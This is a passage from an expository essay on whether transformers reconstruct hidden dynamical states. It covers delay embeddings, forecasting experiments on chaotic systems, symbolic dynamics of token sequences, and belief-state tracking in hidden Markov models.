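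All the measures improved during training. The recurrent networks started well ahead, and the transformers gradually approached them. Networks that predicted better also tended to have better decoding and neighbour overlap. The reported correlations with performance were 0.76 for nonlinear decoding, 0.56 for linear decoding and 0.64 for overlap. (The caption to the scatter plots labels these figures $R^2$. If that is right, the correlations would be about 0.87, 0.75 and 0.80.) Conditional variance did not correlate with performance. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that the MLP after the layer was wide enough to handle badly arranged vectors. The result is still awkward, because conditional variance is the closest of the three measures to predictability itself.

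The correlations also seem to pool both architectures and all four widths. Recurrent networks predicted better and had better reconstructions, so some of the correlation may come from differences between the architectures. The evidence would be more convincing if the correlation held among transformers of a single width.

The recurrent networks had a head start because their state $s_t$ is a set of weighted sums of past inputs, with weights that don't depend on the readings, as applying the update repeatedly shows. These sums form a filtered delay vector, and five independent ones are enough for the Lorenz attractor, so even a random recurrent unit of width 10 should separate most states. An untrained attention layer probably spreads its weights almost evenly over the past, which leaves little more than a long-run average, so the transformers had to learn to keep the information that separates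 states.

Ostrow and colleagues also describe the recurrent networks as more sensitive to noise. The recurrent networks had lower prediction error than the transformers at every noise level, but their error grew by a larger percentage when the noise variance rose from 0 to 0.1. The same absolute increase is a larger percentage of a smaller starting error, so the transformers' advantage here is limited.

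Ostrow and colleagues suggest that a possible reason is how the vectors spread out. In two sample networks, the *participation ratio*, which measures how evenly variance is shared among directions, was 2.47 for the transformer and 1.29 for the recurrent network, compared with roughly 1.9 for the Lorenz attractor. The spread may well affect robustness, but the ratio gives little evidence about whether the map is one-to-one. For example, stretching a round, flat cloud of points threefold along one axis lowers its participation ratio from 2 to 1.22 without merging any points.

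### Forecasting without the whole state

The Van der Pol oscillator is a better system for separating forecasting from reconstruction, because it has only one hidden variable. It obeys

$$\ddot x = \mu(1-x^2)\dot x - x,$$

and its state consists of the position $x$ and the velocity $\dot x$. Duthé and colleagues set $\mu = 0.5$, trained one-layer transformers on 1,500 short trajectories and tested them on the closed loop that the oscillator settles onto.

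When the models received both variables, adding past states made almost no difference to the error. An MLP with only the current state had a mean squared error of $1.5\times10^{-7}$, and transformers with five past states had errors between $1\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$. The results were very different when the models received only the position.

| Model | Position readings | Mean squared error |
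|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | $2.5\times10^{-2}$ |
| Cubic polynomial | 5 | $2.2\times10^{-3}$ |
| Transformer, width 1 or 2, no positional encoding | 5 | $1.8\times10^{-3}$ |
| Transformer, width 1, positional encoding | 5 | $5.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| Transformer, width 2, positional encoding | 5 | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ |

The MLP got only one reading, so the gap between it and the transformers shows the value of history but not of attention. The polynomial, a fairer comparison, does nearly as well as the transformers without positional encoding, but the best transformer has about a hundredth of the polynomial's error. An MLP with all five readings would have been a stronger baseline. The best transformer still has about 200 times the error of its fully observed counterpart, so it makes up for most, but not all, of the missing velocity.

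For the model of width 1, Duthé and colleagues plot the internal number against the position and find two internal values for each position, one for each direction of motion. But the MLP that makes the forecast receives only the internal number, not the position. Any continuous map from a closed loop to a line merges some states, so this model can't have recovered the state. Its error is still about a fortieth of that of the MLP with one reading. A forecast of the next position is also a single number, and merging two states does no harm if they have the same next position. Good one-step forecasts therefore don't require a reconstruction, even in a system this simple. At width 2 the whole loop fits, and Duthé and colleagues find one in the model's internal vectors.

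### A surface seen from one point

Their next system, the Chafee–Infante equation, describes a quantity $u$ that reacts and diffuses along a line of length $\pi$, with $u = 0$ at both ends:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = u - u^3 + \nu\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}.$$

A full state is a curve, which takes infinitely many numbers to specify. But when $\nu = 0.16$, the long-term motion lies on a two-dimensional surface, and the amplitudes $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ of two sine waves identify each point on it. Duthé and colleagues gave their transformers five successive readings of $u$ at one place near the left end, and trained ten models for each setting.

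Models of width 2 were unreliable. Some forecast worse than an MLP given a single reading, and their internal vectors bunched into a thick curve instead of spreading over a surface. Models of width 3 had the lowest typical errors. Their vectors formed a surface on which $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and the size of a third wave varied smoothly, although the models had not been given any of these quantities.

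Duthé and colleagues conclude that the model needs spare width. They argue that a model of width 2 has to unfold the delay vectors and compress them at the same time, while a third entry lets it unfold them first and leave the compression to the MLP. This is plausible for models with positional encoding. Without positional encoding, however, a single head gives only two coordinates at any width, so models of width 2 and width 3 can compute exactly the same forecasts and the third entry adds no capacity. Since positional encoding made no systematic difference at either width, a likelier explanation is that training finds a good solution more reliably in the wider model.

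Duthé and colleagues also suggest that symmetry makes the problem harder. If $u$ solves the equation, so does $-u$. When they plot each reading against the previous one, opposite halves of the surface nearly coincide, which they take as evidence that the delay map merges states. But changing the sign of $u$ also changes the sign of every reading, so opposite states have opposite records rather than identical ones. The overlap is unsurprising because the plot uses only two readings, and separating all the states on a two-dimensional surface can take five readings.

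Swapping left and right turns one solution into another, reversing the sign of $\phi_2$ but leaving the value at the midpoint of the line unchanged. A sensor at the midpoint would therefore produce the same readings forever for two mirror-image states, and no transformer could tell the states apart from those readings, however wide it was or however many delays it received.

### A hidden variable that never changes

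In the last of these experiments, fluid flows past a cylinder and vortices peel off behind it in a regular cycle. The details of the cycle depend on the *Reynolds number*, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. This number is constant along each trajectory but differs between them, so it is a hidden variable unless the model receives it as input. Duthé and colleagues trained one model on the horizontal velocity at a single point and another on the same velocity plus the Reynolds number.

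The models with and without the Reynolds number both predicted the next reading well, with average errors no larger than about 0.023 at any Reynolds number tested. In the internal state of the model without it, the cycles for different flows lay on top of each other, while in the other model they separated into an orderly family. Duthé and colleagues used a kernel regression to estimate the horizontal velocity over the whole flow from each model's three internal numbers. The error was about 67 times larger for the model without the Reynolds number.

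Reconstruction theory suggests that the models received enough readings to identify both the position around the cycle and the Reynolds number. These two variables make the family of cycles two-dimensional, so five noise-free readings should generally suffice, and the models received between five and seven. Duthé and colleagues attribute the overlap to training, which rewards only accuracy on the next reading and doesn't require the model to keep different flows apart. They conclude that forecasting accurately is not equivalent to identifying the state.

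The successful model is weaker evidence of reconstruction, because it received the missing variable as an input. The regression test also split the samples at random, so most test samples had close neighbours from the same repeating flow in the training data. The test shows that the internal vectors distinguish the flows in the data set, but not that they would do so for a new Reynolds number.

### Copying from the context

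After training on many different series, larger forecasting models can continue a series from a system that was not in their training data, without further training. This *zero-shot* forecasting looks like strong evidence of reconstruction, since the model must infer the new system's behaviour from the context alone.

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, found a simpler explanation for much of it. Chronos, a transformer that converts readings into tokens, often forecasts chaotic systems by copying. They turned this strategy into an algorithm with no training at all:

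1. Take the last $D$ readings.
2. Find the earlier stretch of $D$ readings in the context that most resembles them.
3. Copy whatever followed that stretch, and repeat the copied section if the forecast needs to be longer.

Zhang and Gilpin tested the algorithm on 135 chaotic systems. With 512 readings of context, it had lower forecast errors than Chronos and five other pretrained models. It also had a lower error on measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits, averaging 0.083 over 50 steps, compared with 0.111 for the best pretrained model.

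Copying works because the last $D$ readings form a delay vector. If the delay map is an embedding, a similar earlier vector came from a similar state, so what followed it should resemble what comes next. The algorithm uses this reconstruction, which is already in the window, and doesn't compute a hidden variable or an update rule. A transformer could also forecast a new system well by copying.

The theory even predicts how fast copying improves. The distance to the nearest of $L$ earlier points on an attractor of dimension $d$ shrinks roughly as

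$$L^{-1/d},$$

and the one-step error is proportional to that distance. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as much context when $d = 2$ and 32 times as much when $d = 5$. Across the 135 systems, Zhang and Gilpin found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between the observed exponents and $1/d$. Other researchers had already seen errors fall as a power of context length when language models forecast dynamical systems, and copying would be enough to produce that pattern.

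Transformers do not forecast only by copying. Chronos beat the copying algorithm when the context was short, perhaps because it is good at continuing local trends. Bao and colleagues argue that small transformers use a more general method. They trained two-layer models on one system and tested them on others, including a ring-shaped system whose number of variables they could increase from 3 to 25. To measure how much history each model used, they compared its output with *Markov chains*, which are tables of next-token probabilities given the last $k$ tokens, and found which $k$ matched best. The best $k$ grew in proportion to the dimension of the attractor, even though the models received only one variable.

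This is part of their evidence that the models perform a delay embedding, and the proportionality agrees with Takens' theorem. But any good forecaster needs more history when the source is more complicated, so the result doesn't show that an internal vector identifies the source's state. They also found that the models' long-run transition patterns resembled those of the full system, and suggest that the models count what followed earlier occurrences of the current short sequence. Such counting goes beyond copying a single match, but it is still a way of looking up similar delay vectors in the context.

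*Test-Time Forecasting* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different possibility, in which a looped transformer uses its repeated passes to fit an update rule to the context by gradient descent. The paper still treats it as an open question whether existing pretrained models learn general forecasting strategies.

Other designs build in delay vectors from the start. *LETS Forecast* (2025) forms delay vectors, maps them into a learned space and forecasts from a weighted average over similar vectors, a softer version of the nearest-neighbour search. In *A Time-Series Foundation Model by Universal Delay Embedding* (2025), Wang, Tao and colleagues stack delay vectors into a matrix, cut it into rectangular patches and process these like pieces of an image. They report that their model's mean squared error is on average over 20% lower than that of other pretrained models.

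Arranging the readings into patches of delay vectors may be a useful way to present the data, but it adds no information, because a patch with $p$ rows and $q$ columns contains only $p+q-1$ different readings. Wang and colleagues also write that patches from a chaotic system keep the shape of the original attractor, but Takens' theorem applies to the set of all delay vectors, and one patch covers only a short stretch of a single trajectory. Because the design supplies the delay vectors, better forecasts show that they are helpful inputs but don't show that transformers construct them unaided.

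### Short forecasts and long-run behaviour

Forecasters compare short-term accuracy to predicting the weather. A surrogate must reproduce a system's long-run statistics, which they compare to predicting the climate. A model can do either one well without the other.

Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) built Panda, a transformer for short-term forecasting. They trained it only on simulations of about 20,000 chaotic systems, which they generated by altering and combining 129 known ones. Panda reads the data in patches of 16 readings, a choice they justify with Takens' theorem. On 9,300 held-out systems, it forecast more accurately than Chronos and several other models. But *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found that, on a model of a food chain, Panda followed several cycles closely and could then drift towards a fixed point, losing the attractor.

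A model may forecast a flat line because its training loss favors one. Once the exact trajectory becomes unpredictable, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible futures, which soon stops changing. Zhang and Gilpin note that several models trained on squared error settle at the mean. Chronos is instead trained to predict probabilities over tokens, and its samples keep oscillating.

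*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduces DynaMix, a recurrent model with about 10,000 parameters, designed to reproduce a system's climate, meaning its long-term statistics. During training, it runs for long stretches on its own predictions, with occasional corrections from the data. On 54 test systems, DynaMix matched the best pretrained transformers over ten steps and reproduced the attractors' geometry and frequency content much better over 10,000 steps. Panda was among the models it beat, although Panda's training data included variations of the test systems.

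A simplified version shows why the training objective matters so much. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, reduced DynaMix to a rule that needs only one parameter. If $z_t$ is the current state of the forecast, $c$ the nearest point in the context and $c'$ the point that followed it, then

$$z_{t+1} = c' + \alpha\,(z_t - c).$$

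With $\alpha = 0$, the rule copies the context, provided that the context points are delay vectors. With $\alpha = 1$, the forecast moves parallel to the context at a constant distance. With $\alpha$ above 1, the distance grows at each step until a different context point becomes the nearest, which can produce bounded chaos. Hemmer and colleagues prove that pure copying cannot produce bounded chaos, because the forecast always ends up repeating a cycle.

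Fitting the rule to 54 chaotic systems by minimising the one-step error mostly gave values of $\alpha$ below 1, at which the rule is not chaotic. Fitting it to match their long-run geometry mostly gave values just above 1, with a median of about 1.01, at which the gap between nearby trajectories doubles in about 70 steps. The rule's rate of divergence correlated with that of the real systems at about 0.90 after the long-run fit, compared with 0.18 after the one-step fit. Most transformers are trained on short forecasts, so their poor long-run behaviour need not mean that they lack information about the state.

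The two research groups disagree about how well copying performs on long-run measures. Zhang and Gilpin found that copying reproduced attractors and frequency content better than DynaMix did, while Hemmer and colleagues rank their own rule above copying. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Zhang and Gilpin had every model forecast each variable separately, which puts DynaMix at a disadvantage because it is designed to use all the variables together. A copied cycle can also be so long that it looks chaotic for the whole test. Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge that copying can "game both short- and long-term accuracy metrics".

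Starting a forecast outside the region that the context covers is a harder test for copying, because the copying rule can only jump back onto the context. Hemmer and Durstewitz ran this test on a two-variable oscillator, and DynaMix approached the correct cycle from new starting points. Zhang and Gilpin similarly recommend testing whether models can infer unobserved parameters or predict a change to a new kind of behaviour.

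Long-run accuracy is not evidence that a model recovers hidden variables either, unless some variables are hidden from the model. DynaMix and the one-parameter rule normally receive every variable of a simulated system. When only one variable is available, Hemmer and Durstewitz construct delay vectors or add artificial oscillating signals before running the model. These results concern how well the models reproduce a system's behaviour, not whether they recover its missing variables.

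### Decoding a variable and using it

If a decoder can predict a hidden variable on new data from a model's internal vector, that vector contains information about the variable. This is a real finding, since compression could have destroyed the information. But the information may have come straight from the input window. A powerful enough decoder could recover the same variable from the raw readings whenever Takens' theorem applies, and untrained recurrent networks did fairly well in Ostrow and colleagues' tests. A useful comparison would therefore apply the same decoder to the raw window and to an untrained model.

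Nor does successful decoding show that the forecast depends on the variable. The Lorenz system gives a sense of how little it might. Over one step of length $\tau$, a change $\delta z$ in the hidden variable changes the next value of $x$ by about

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,x\,\tau^2\,\delta z.$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and $x = 10$, even a large change in $z$ of 10 moves the next reading by only 0.05, while the noise in Ostrow and colleagues' main experiment had a standard deviation of 0.32. A network could therefore predict the next step almost as accurately without using $z$, even if a decoder could read $z$ from its vectors. The correlation between decoding and prediction doesn't establish that the network uses $z$, because better training could improve both independently. Decoding experiments on token sequences, where the target is a belief state, have the same limitation.

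An intervention would be more informative. Researchers could alter the internal vector so that the decoded $z$ changes but the decoded $x$ and $y$ do not, then let the model forecast for many steps. If the model uses $z$, the forecast should change as the Lorenz equations require. Ostrow and colleagues did not test this. Duthé and colleagues describe related work by Rio Fear and others, who made behaviours such as vorticity appear or disappear in a large physics model's forecasts by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. This is evidence that the model uses that direction, but vorticity can be calculated directly from a velocity field, so the experiment still needs to be done with a variable that the model never received.

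## What breaks when the observations are discrete tokens?

A language model receives tokens from a finite vocabulary, whereas the forecasting models above received numbers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) works through the example of GPT-2 small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024. Takens' theorem doesn't cover discrete observations like these.

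### Why a token can't vary smoothly

Suppose the camera on the pendulum is replaced by a device that prints L when the weight is left of centre and R otherwise. The output jumps as the weight swings through the bottom. Changing the labels wouldn't help, because a continuous function from a connected state space to discrete tokens must be constant. There is nothing between one token and another, so continuity requires every state to have a neighbourhood in which the token stays the same. The states that share a token therefore form an open set, and the sets for different tokens don't overlap. A connected space cannot be divided into several separate open sets, so all states must share one token.

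*Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) relaxes Takens' requirement from smooth readings to continuous ones, but the argument above also rules out continuous readings.

The word "generic" also loses its usual meaning. In the theorems, an arbitrarily small change can repair a bad observation function, but the smallest change to a token is to replace it with a different one. The boundaries between regions can still move slightly, but for a chaotic system that can just as easily ruin a good observation function as repair a bad one. *Delay Embedding of Periodic Orbits Using a Fixed Observation Function* also points out that in many applications nobody can adjust the observation function.

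A second problem is that $n$ readings from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can produce at most $V^n$ different records. A loop of pendulum states has infinitely many points, so some of them must produce the same record, and no finite number of delays gives an embedding. Even GPT-2's full window allows only finitely many records, about $10^{4814}$.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because digital instruments have the same limitation. The angle sensor that was precise to 0.7 degrees had only about 514 possible readings, and Chronos forecasts well after rounding its data into tokens. Rounding to a fine scale acts like a little noise because neighbouring values come from neighbouring states, but a vocabulary of words has no such scale. Reconstruction depends on whether the regions shrink towards single states as the record gets longer.

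### What a long record can recover

*Symbolic dynamics* is the branch of mathematics that deals with this question. It starts from a *partition*, which divides the state space into cells and gives each a label (Shalizi, 2009, *Symbolic Dynamics; Making Discrete Stochastic Processes from Continuous Deterministic Dynamics*). A trajectory is recorded as the sequence of labels of the cells it visits, and each further label narrows down where it could have started. The partition is *generating* if an infinite sequence of labels identifies a single starting state, at least for almost every state.

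The doubling map is the simplest example. Its state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and its rule is

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1,$$

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The device prints 0 if $x$ is below one half and 1 otherwise. Doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place to the left, so the tokens are the binary digits of the starting state. From 0.3 the system goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the device prints 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The first token places the start between 0 and 0.5, the second narrows this to between 0.25 and 0.5, and all five place it between 0.28125 and 0.3125. In general, $n$ tokens locate $x$ to within $2^{-n}$, so twenty are enough for an accuracy of one part in a million.

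The infinite record identifies the starting state exactly, but the map from states to records is not an embedding because it is discontinuous. A state just below 0.5 has a record that begins 0, 1, 1, 1, while the record of 0.5 begins 1, 0, 0, 0. The inverse map is continuous, since records that agree for $n$ tokens come from states within $2^{-n}$ of each other.

A more important difference from Takens' theorem is that these tokens locate the *first* state. The uncertainty doubles at every step, so by the time the device has printed $n$ tokens, the interval of length $2^{-n}$ has grown to cover every possible state. The tokens so far therefore give no information about the current state. If every starting state is equally likely, the two possible next tokens are also equally likely, even though one exact reading of $x$ would have determined all the later ones.

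The *entropy rate* of a record is the average uncertainty about the next token given the entire past. By the Kolmogorov–Sinai theorem, which *Complementability and maximality in different contexts* (2018) states for invertible systems, the record from a generating partition has the same entropy rate as the system. If that rate is positive, as it is in chaotic systems, the past tokens don't always determine the next one, even though the source is deterministic. For invertible systems, the definition of a generating partition uses future tokens as well as past ones. A language model receives only past tokens, so it could not predict every token from a chaotic source with certainty, even with an ideal partition.

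Sources without chaos are easier. *Some Generic Properties of Processes* (2025) proves that if a system is *ergodic* and has zero entropy, a generic partition into two cells is generating. Ergodic means roughly that the system's long-run behaviour doesn't split into separate parts.

Generating partitions still exist when entropy is positive. By Krieger's theorem, an invertible, ergodic system with an entropy of $h$ bits per step has one with at most $\lfloor 2^h \rfloor + 1$ cells. GPT-2's vocabulary would be large enough for any such system with entropy below about 15.6 bits per step, so the number of tokens is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the theorem guarantees only that some partition works, and Kennel and Buhl (2002), in *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data*, warn that simple partitions, unlike delay vectors, are "not generically satisfactory".

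### The cost of a misplaced boundary

Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, measured what a bad partition does to a record. Their main example was the tent map,

$$f(x) = 1 - 2\,\lvert x - \tfrac12 \rvert,$$

which doubles numbers in the left half of the interval and both doubles and reverses those in the right half. A boundary at one half is generating. Bollt and colleagues moved it to $\tfrac12 + d$ and labelled the states below it $a$ and those above it $b$.

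If the boundary is at 0.6, the states 0.45 and 0.55 both have the label $a$ and both go to 0.9, so their records never differ. The same is true of 0.225 and 0.275, which lead to 0.45 and 0.55. Almost every trajectory eventually enters the band between 0.4 and 0.6, so almost every state shares its record with another state.

The researchers summarised the damage by the record's topological entropy, the long-run value of $\tfrac1n \ln N_n$, where $N_n$ is the number of different sequences of $n$ labels that can occur. Their method gives the exact entropy for a few boundaries.

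| Boundary | Displacement $d$ | Possible runs of $b$ between two $a$'s | Topological entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | any length | 0.693 |
| 3/8 | −1/8 | 2 or more | 0.562 |
| 5/16 | −3/16 | 2, or 4 or more | 0.515 |
| 1/4 | −1/4 | 2 or more | 0.562 |
| 0 | −1/2 | none, because every label is $b$ | 0 |

The entropy falls, rises again and then falls to zero. Bollt and colleagues explain the rise with the sequence $abbba$. The trajectory 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24 produces this sequence when the boundary is at 3/8. No trajectory produces it at 5/16, but at 1/4 other trajectories do, such as 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08. Over the full range of $d$, the entropy reverses direction many times. They found the same irregular pattern in the two-variable Hénon map and in measurements of an oscillating chemical reaction.

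The boundaries at 3/8 and 1/4 allow the same sequences, although they label an eighth of the states differently. So the list of sequences that occur doesn't reveal where the boundary is, let alone whether it is in the right place.

Kennel and Buhl adapted the false-neighbours test for delay vectors to find good partition boundaries. Their method adjusts the partition until similar stretches of symbols come from nearby states. But it requires the continuous states, or a reconstruction of them, for comparison, and noise rules out an exactly generating partition. *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026) still describes the generating partition as the field's ultimate theoretical ideal.

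Nobody can run this comparison for text, because there is no record of the continuous states behind it. Changing the tokeniser wouldn't help, because GPT-2's tokeniser is already reversible and loses none of the text. Any missing information was lost earlier, when a writer put a thought or an event into words.

### What system does text observe?

Doxas, Meiss and colleagues (2023), in *Narrative as a Dynamical System*, argue that a novel's paragraphs are an observable of a dynamical system, in Takens' sense. They reduced each paragraph of *War and Peace* to a single number, formed delay vectors from successive paragraphs and estimated the dimension of the resulting set. As they lengthened the vectors, the estimate levelled off near the dimension they had measured for the book as a whole, but it kept rising when they shuffled the paragraphs.

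The shuffled control shows that the order of the paragraphs matters, but not that the source is deterministic. Shuffling would have a similar effect on a random series that drifts slowly. The path of a random walk, for example, has dimension two even when plotted with many delays. A better control would be a random series with the same paragraph-to-paragraph correlations.

The main experiment by Doxas and colleagues has a similar weakness. They collected 1,731 contest stories in three groups. The stories in each group had the same number of paragraphs and shared two fixed paragraphs. They represented each paragraph as a vector, averaged the vectors at each paragraph position within a group, and looked for the path through these averages with the least "action", a quantity from physics. Near the fixed paragraphs, this path visited the averages in almost the right order. But they had set the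 potential energy to zero and given every paragraph one unit of time, so the action was just the sum of squared distances between neighbours on the path. The result shows that the average story drifts gradually away from a shared opening and towards a shared ending, a real regularity that gives little evidence about a hidden state.

If the hidden system is the writer and whatever the writer is describing, it constantly receives new information from conversations, books and the news. It is therefore not autonomous unless its state also includes the sources of that information, and the state could end up including most of the world.

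A finite-dimensional attractor would also require the system to settle onto a small set of states. The Lorenz system keeps returning close to states it has visited before, and forecasting from similar delay vectors depends on this. Some features of text, such as grammar and stock phrases, do recur, and a low-dimensional description of one of them might work quite well. A writer's knowledge and intentions seem much less likely to settle in this way. A training corpus also combines a few short trajectories from each of a very large number of writers.

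Another difficulty is that tokens are not equally spaced in time. *Numerical Model Construction with Closed Observables* (2015) points out that Takens proved his theorem for equally spaced readings. Two neighbouring words may have been written a second apart or, after a revision, a year apart, and the later word may have been written first. The events described have their own timing, so a single phrase can skip ten years. The spacing also depends on the tokeniser, which may treat a common word as one token and split a rare one into four.

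Irregular timing between observations can be harmless when the system's own state determines when each observation occurs. In Sauer's example, a device fires when a signal reaches a threshold, and the observer records the gaps between firings. If a writer's state similarly determined when the next token came, one step could be defined as whatever happens to the writer between one token and the next. This definition fails when something outside the writer determines the timing, such as a telephone call in the middle of a sentence, and the text doesn't record how long the call lasted.

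### The model as its own system

A language model generating text avoids most of these problems, because its state is the context window and its update rule is known. The number of possible windows is also finite. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the same window always leads to the same next window. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that, in practice, the weights, decoding settings and numerical environment must also stay fixed.

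Pakniyat proves that such a system must end up in a cycle. If the model runs for more steps than there are windows, some window must occur twice, and from then on everything between the two occurrences repeats. He presents this as the reason greedy decoding produces repetitive text.

The proof is correct, but it can't explain the short loops that people observe, which must come from what the models have learned. Under the proof, GPT-2 could generate about $10^{4814}$ tokens before any window recurs. Even an arbitrary rule for choosing tokens would typically run for about $10^{2407}$. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, on competition mathematics. With greedy decoding, it found loops within 30,000 tokens in every model. Larger models in the same family looped less, which the finite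 window doesn't explain either.

The cycle also depends on how the software handles the window. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) notes that generation normally stops at a special end token or a maximum length. Generation may therefore end before the model reaches a cycle. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes a different scheme in which the model reads part of a longer string and adds its output to the end. The state is then the whole string, which can grow without limit, so no state has to recur.

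The conclusion of the embedding theorem holds trivially for a finite set of windows. The windows are isolated points, so every function on them is continuous and every one-to-one function, even one that just numbers them, is an embedding. The set has dimension zero and no shape to preserve. The update also isn't invertible, because two full windows that differ only in their oldest token become identical if the model continues both with the same token.

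Sampling turns the deterministic rule into a Markov chain, with fixed probabilities of moving from each window to the next. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that this chain settles into a single long-run distribution whatever the prompt. Softmax gives every token at least a small probability, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, any full window can eventually lead to any other. The only set of windows the model can never leave is then the set of all full windows, which is too large to be a useful attractor.

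A model may also take a very large number of steps to reach its long-run behavior. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, and measured how many steps it took for the effect of its starting point to fade at different *temperatures* (higher temperatures make sampling more random). It took about 30 steps at a temperature of 2, about 300 at 1, and more than a million at 0.2. For GPT-3, they count about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions. Text of any realistic length could therefore stay in a small region of the state space, and researchers describe such regions as attractors. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) cautions that sampling makes these claims "more fragile" than in systems with a directly specified update rule.

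*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves that an observer who sees the whole context window has nothing to reconstruct. Observability comes into question when part of the window is hidden. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B one of 100 hidden single-token prompts and recorded up to 100 tokens of greedy output. The output often failed to identify the prompt. The largest group of prompts with identical output contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. The counting limit does not explain this failure, because 100 tokens allow far more than 100 distinct outputs.

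### Do continuous vectors rescue the smooth theory?

In the same experiment, different hidden prompts produced different output vectors even when they led to the same tokens. This supports the best defence of the smooth theory, which is that a transformer's internal quantities are continuous even though tokens are discrete. At each step, GPT-2 outputs a list of 50,257 probabilities, which can change by amounts far too small to affect the chosen token.

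The defence doesn't work for token vectors, because GPT-2 has only 50,257 of them and a sequence of token vectors jumps from one to another exactly as the tokens do.

It is much stronger for activations that depend on the whole context. For the doubling map, the sum

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{b_i}{2^i}$$

turns the tokens $b_1, \ldots, b_n$ into an estimate of the starting state that is accurate to $2^{-n}$. An attention head could compute nearly this sum by halving its weights from the oldest token onwards. As the record gets longer, the possible estimates fill the interval ever more densely. Discrete input is therefore no obstacle to representing a continuous variable inside the model.

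However, the model computes its activations and probabilities from the tokens, so they can't contain information about the source that is missing from both the tokens and the training data. If two states of the source always produce the same text, the model's activations will be the same for both. The defence therefore still requires something like a generating partition. It also requires the source to have a finite-dimensional set of states, which no one has shown to be true for text.

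If the system is the model itself, the transformer can be treated as a smooth function of arbitrary input vectors, as Michael Robinson and colleagues do. Theorems about smooth maps then become available, but real text supplies only the vectors in the embedding table, and a property of typical input vectors may not hold for those. Liu and colleagues prove that even when a model's output returns to its input as a continuous vector instead of a token, in some cases the state can never be determined from the output.

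The update during generation causes a further problem. Pakniyat shows that the keys and values a model has stored for earlier tokens form a complete state $X_n$, at least until the window is full. The next state depends only on this one and the new token $w$:

$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w).$$

In GPT-2 small, the stored state grows by 18,432 numbers per token, so its dimension isn't fixed. For a given token, $\varphi$ is smooth in $X_n$, but the choice of token is not. Under greedy decoding, when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the state can switch the choice and change the text that follows. Under sampling, $w$ is partly random, and the stochastic delay theorems are useful only to someone who knows the random inputs. Someone with the full text knows every $w$, but can also compute $X_n$ directly by running the model.

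A good predictor of an unseen source tracks a different continuous quantity, a probability distribution over the source's possible states, and updates it with each new token.

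## Do transformers track belief states instead?

Such a distribution over a source's hidden states is a *belief state*. The theory of belief states covers sources with random behavior and symbolic output, the two features of text that prevent Takens' theorem from applying.

The standard source in this theory is a *hidden Markov model*. It has a finite set of hidden states, and at each step it moves to a new state and emits a token, with fixed probabilities. For each token $x$ there is a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. An observer who knows these matrices and holds the belief $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, updates it on seeing $x$ by Bayes' rule:

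$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to $x$ beforehand.

### Three states and a fractal

The usual test case is a source called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, both labelled A, B and C. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075.

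An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one third. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose that the second token is B. The update has two parts:

1. **Allow for movement.** A state with probability $p$ now has probability $0.9p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.85p$. The belief becomes (0.773, 0.114, 0.114).
2. **Allow for the evidence.** Multiply by the probability that each state emits B, which gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and divide by the total, 0.163. The new belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

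A second B would raise the probability of state B to 0.934. Order matters too, since B followed by A gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052).

A belief assigns a probability to each of the three hidden states, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Seeing A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle near corner A, where the probability of A is at least 0.374. The same holds for B and C, so after the first token every belief has at least one probability of 0.374 or more, which leaves the middle of the triangle empty. Each possible next token then copies the whole pattern, including the hole, into its own smaller triangle. Repeating this produces a fractal of triangles within triangles, with some overlap between the copies. Ten tokens already allow 59,049 sequences. An exact predictor has to distinguish an unlimited number of beliefs,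 even though three hidden states are enough to generate the data.

### From attractors to causal states

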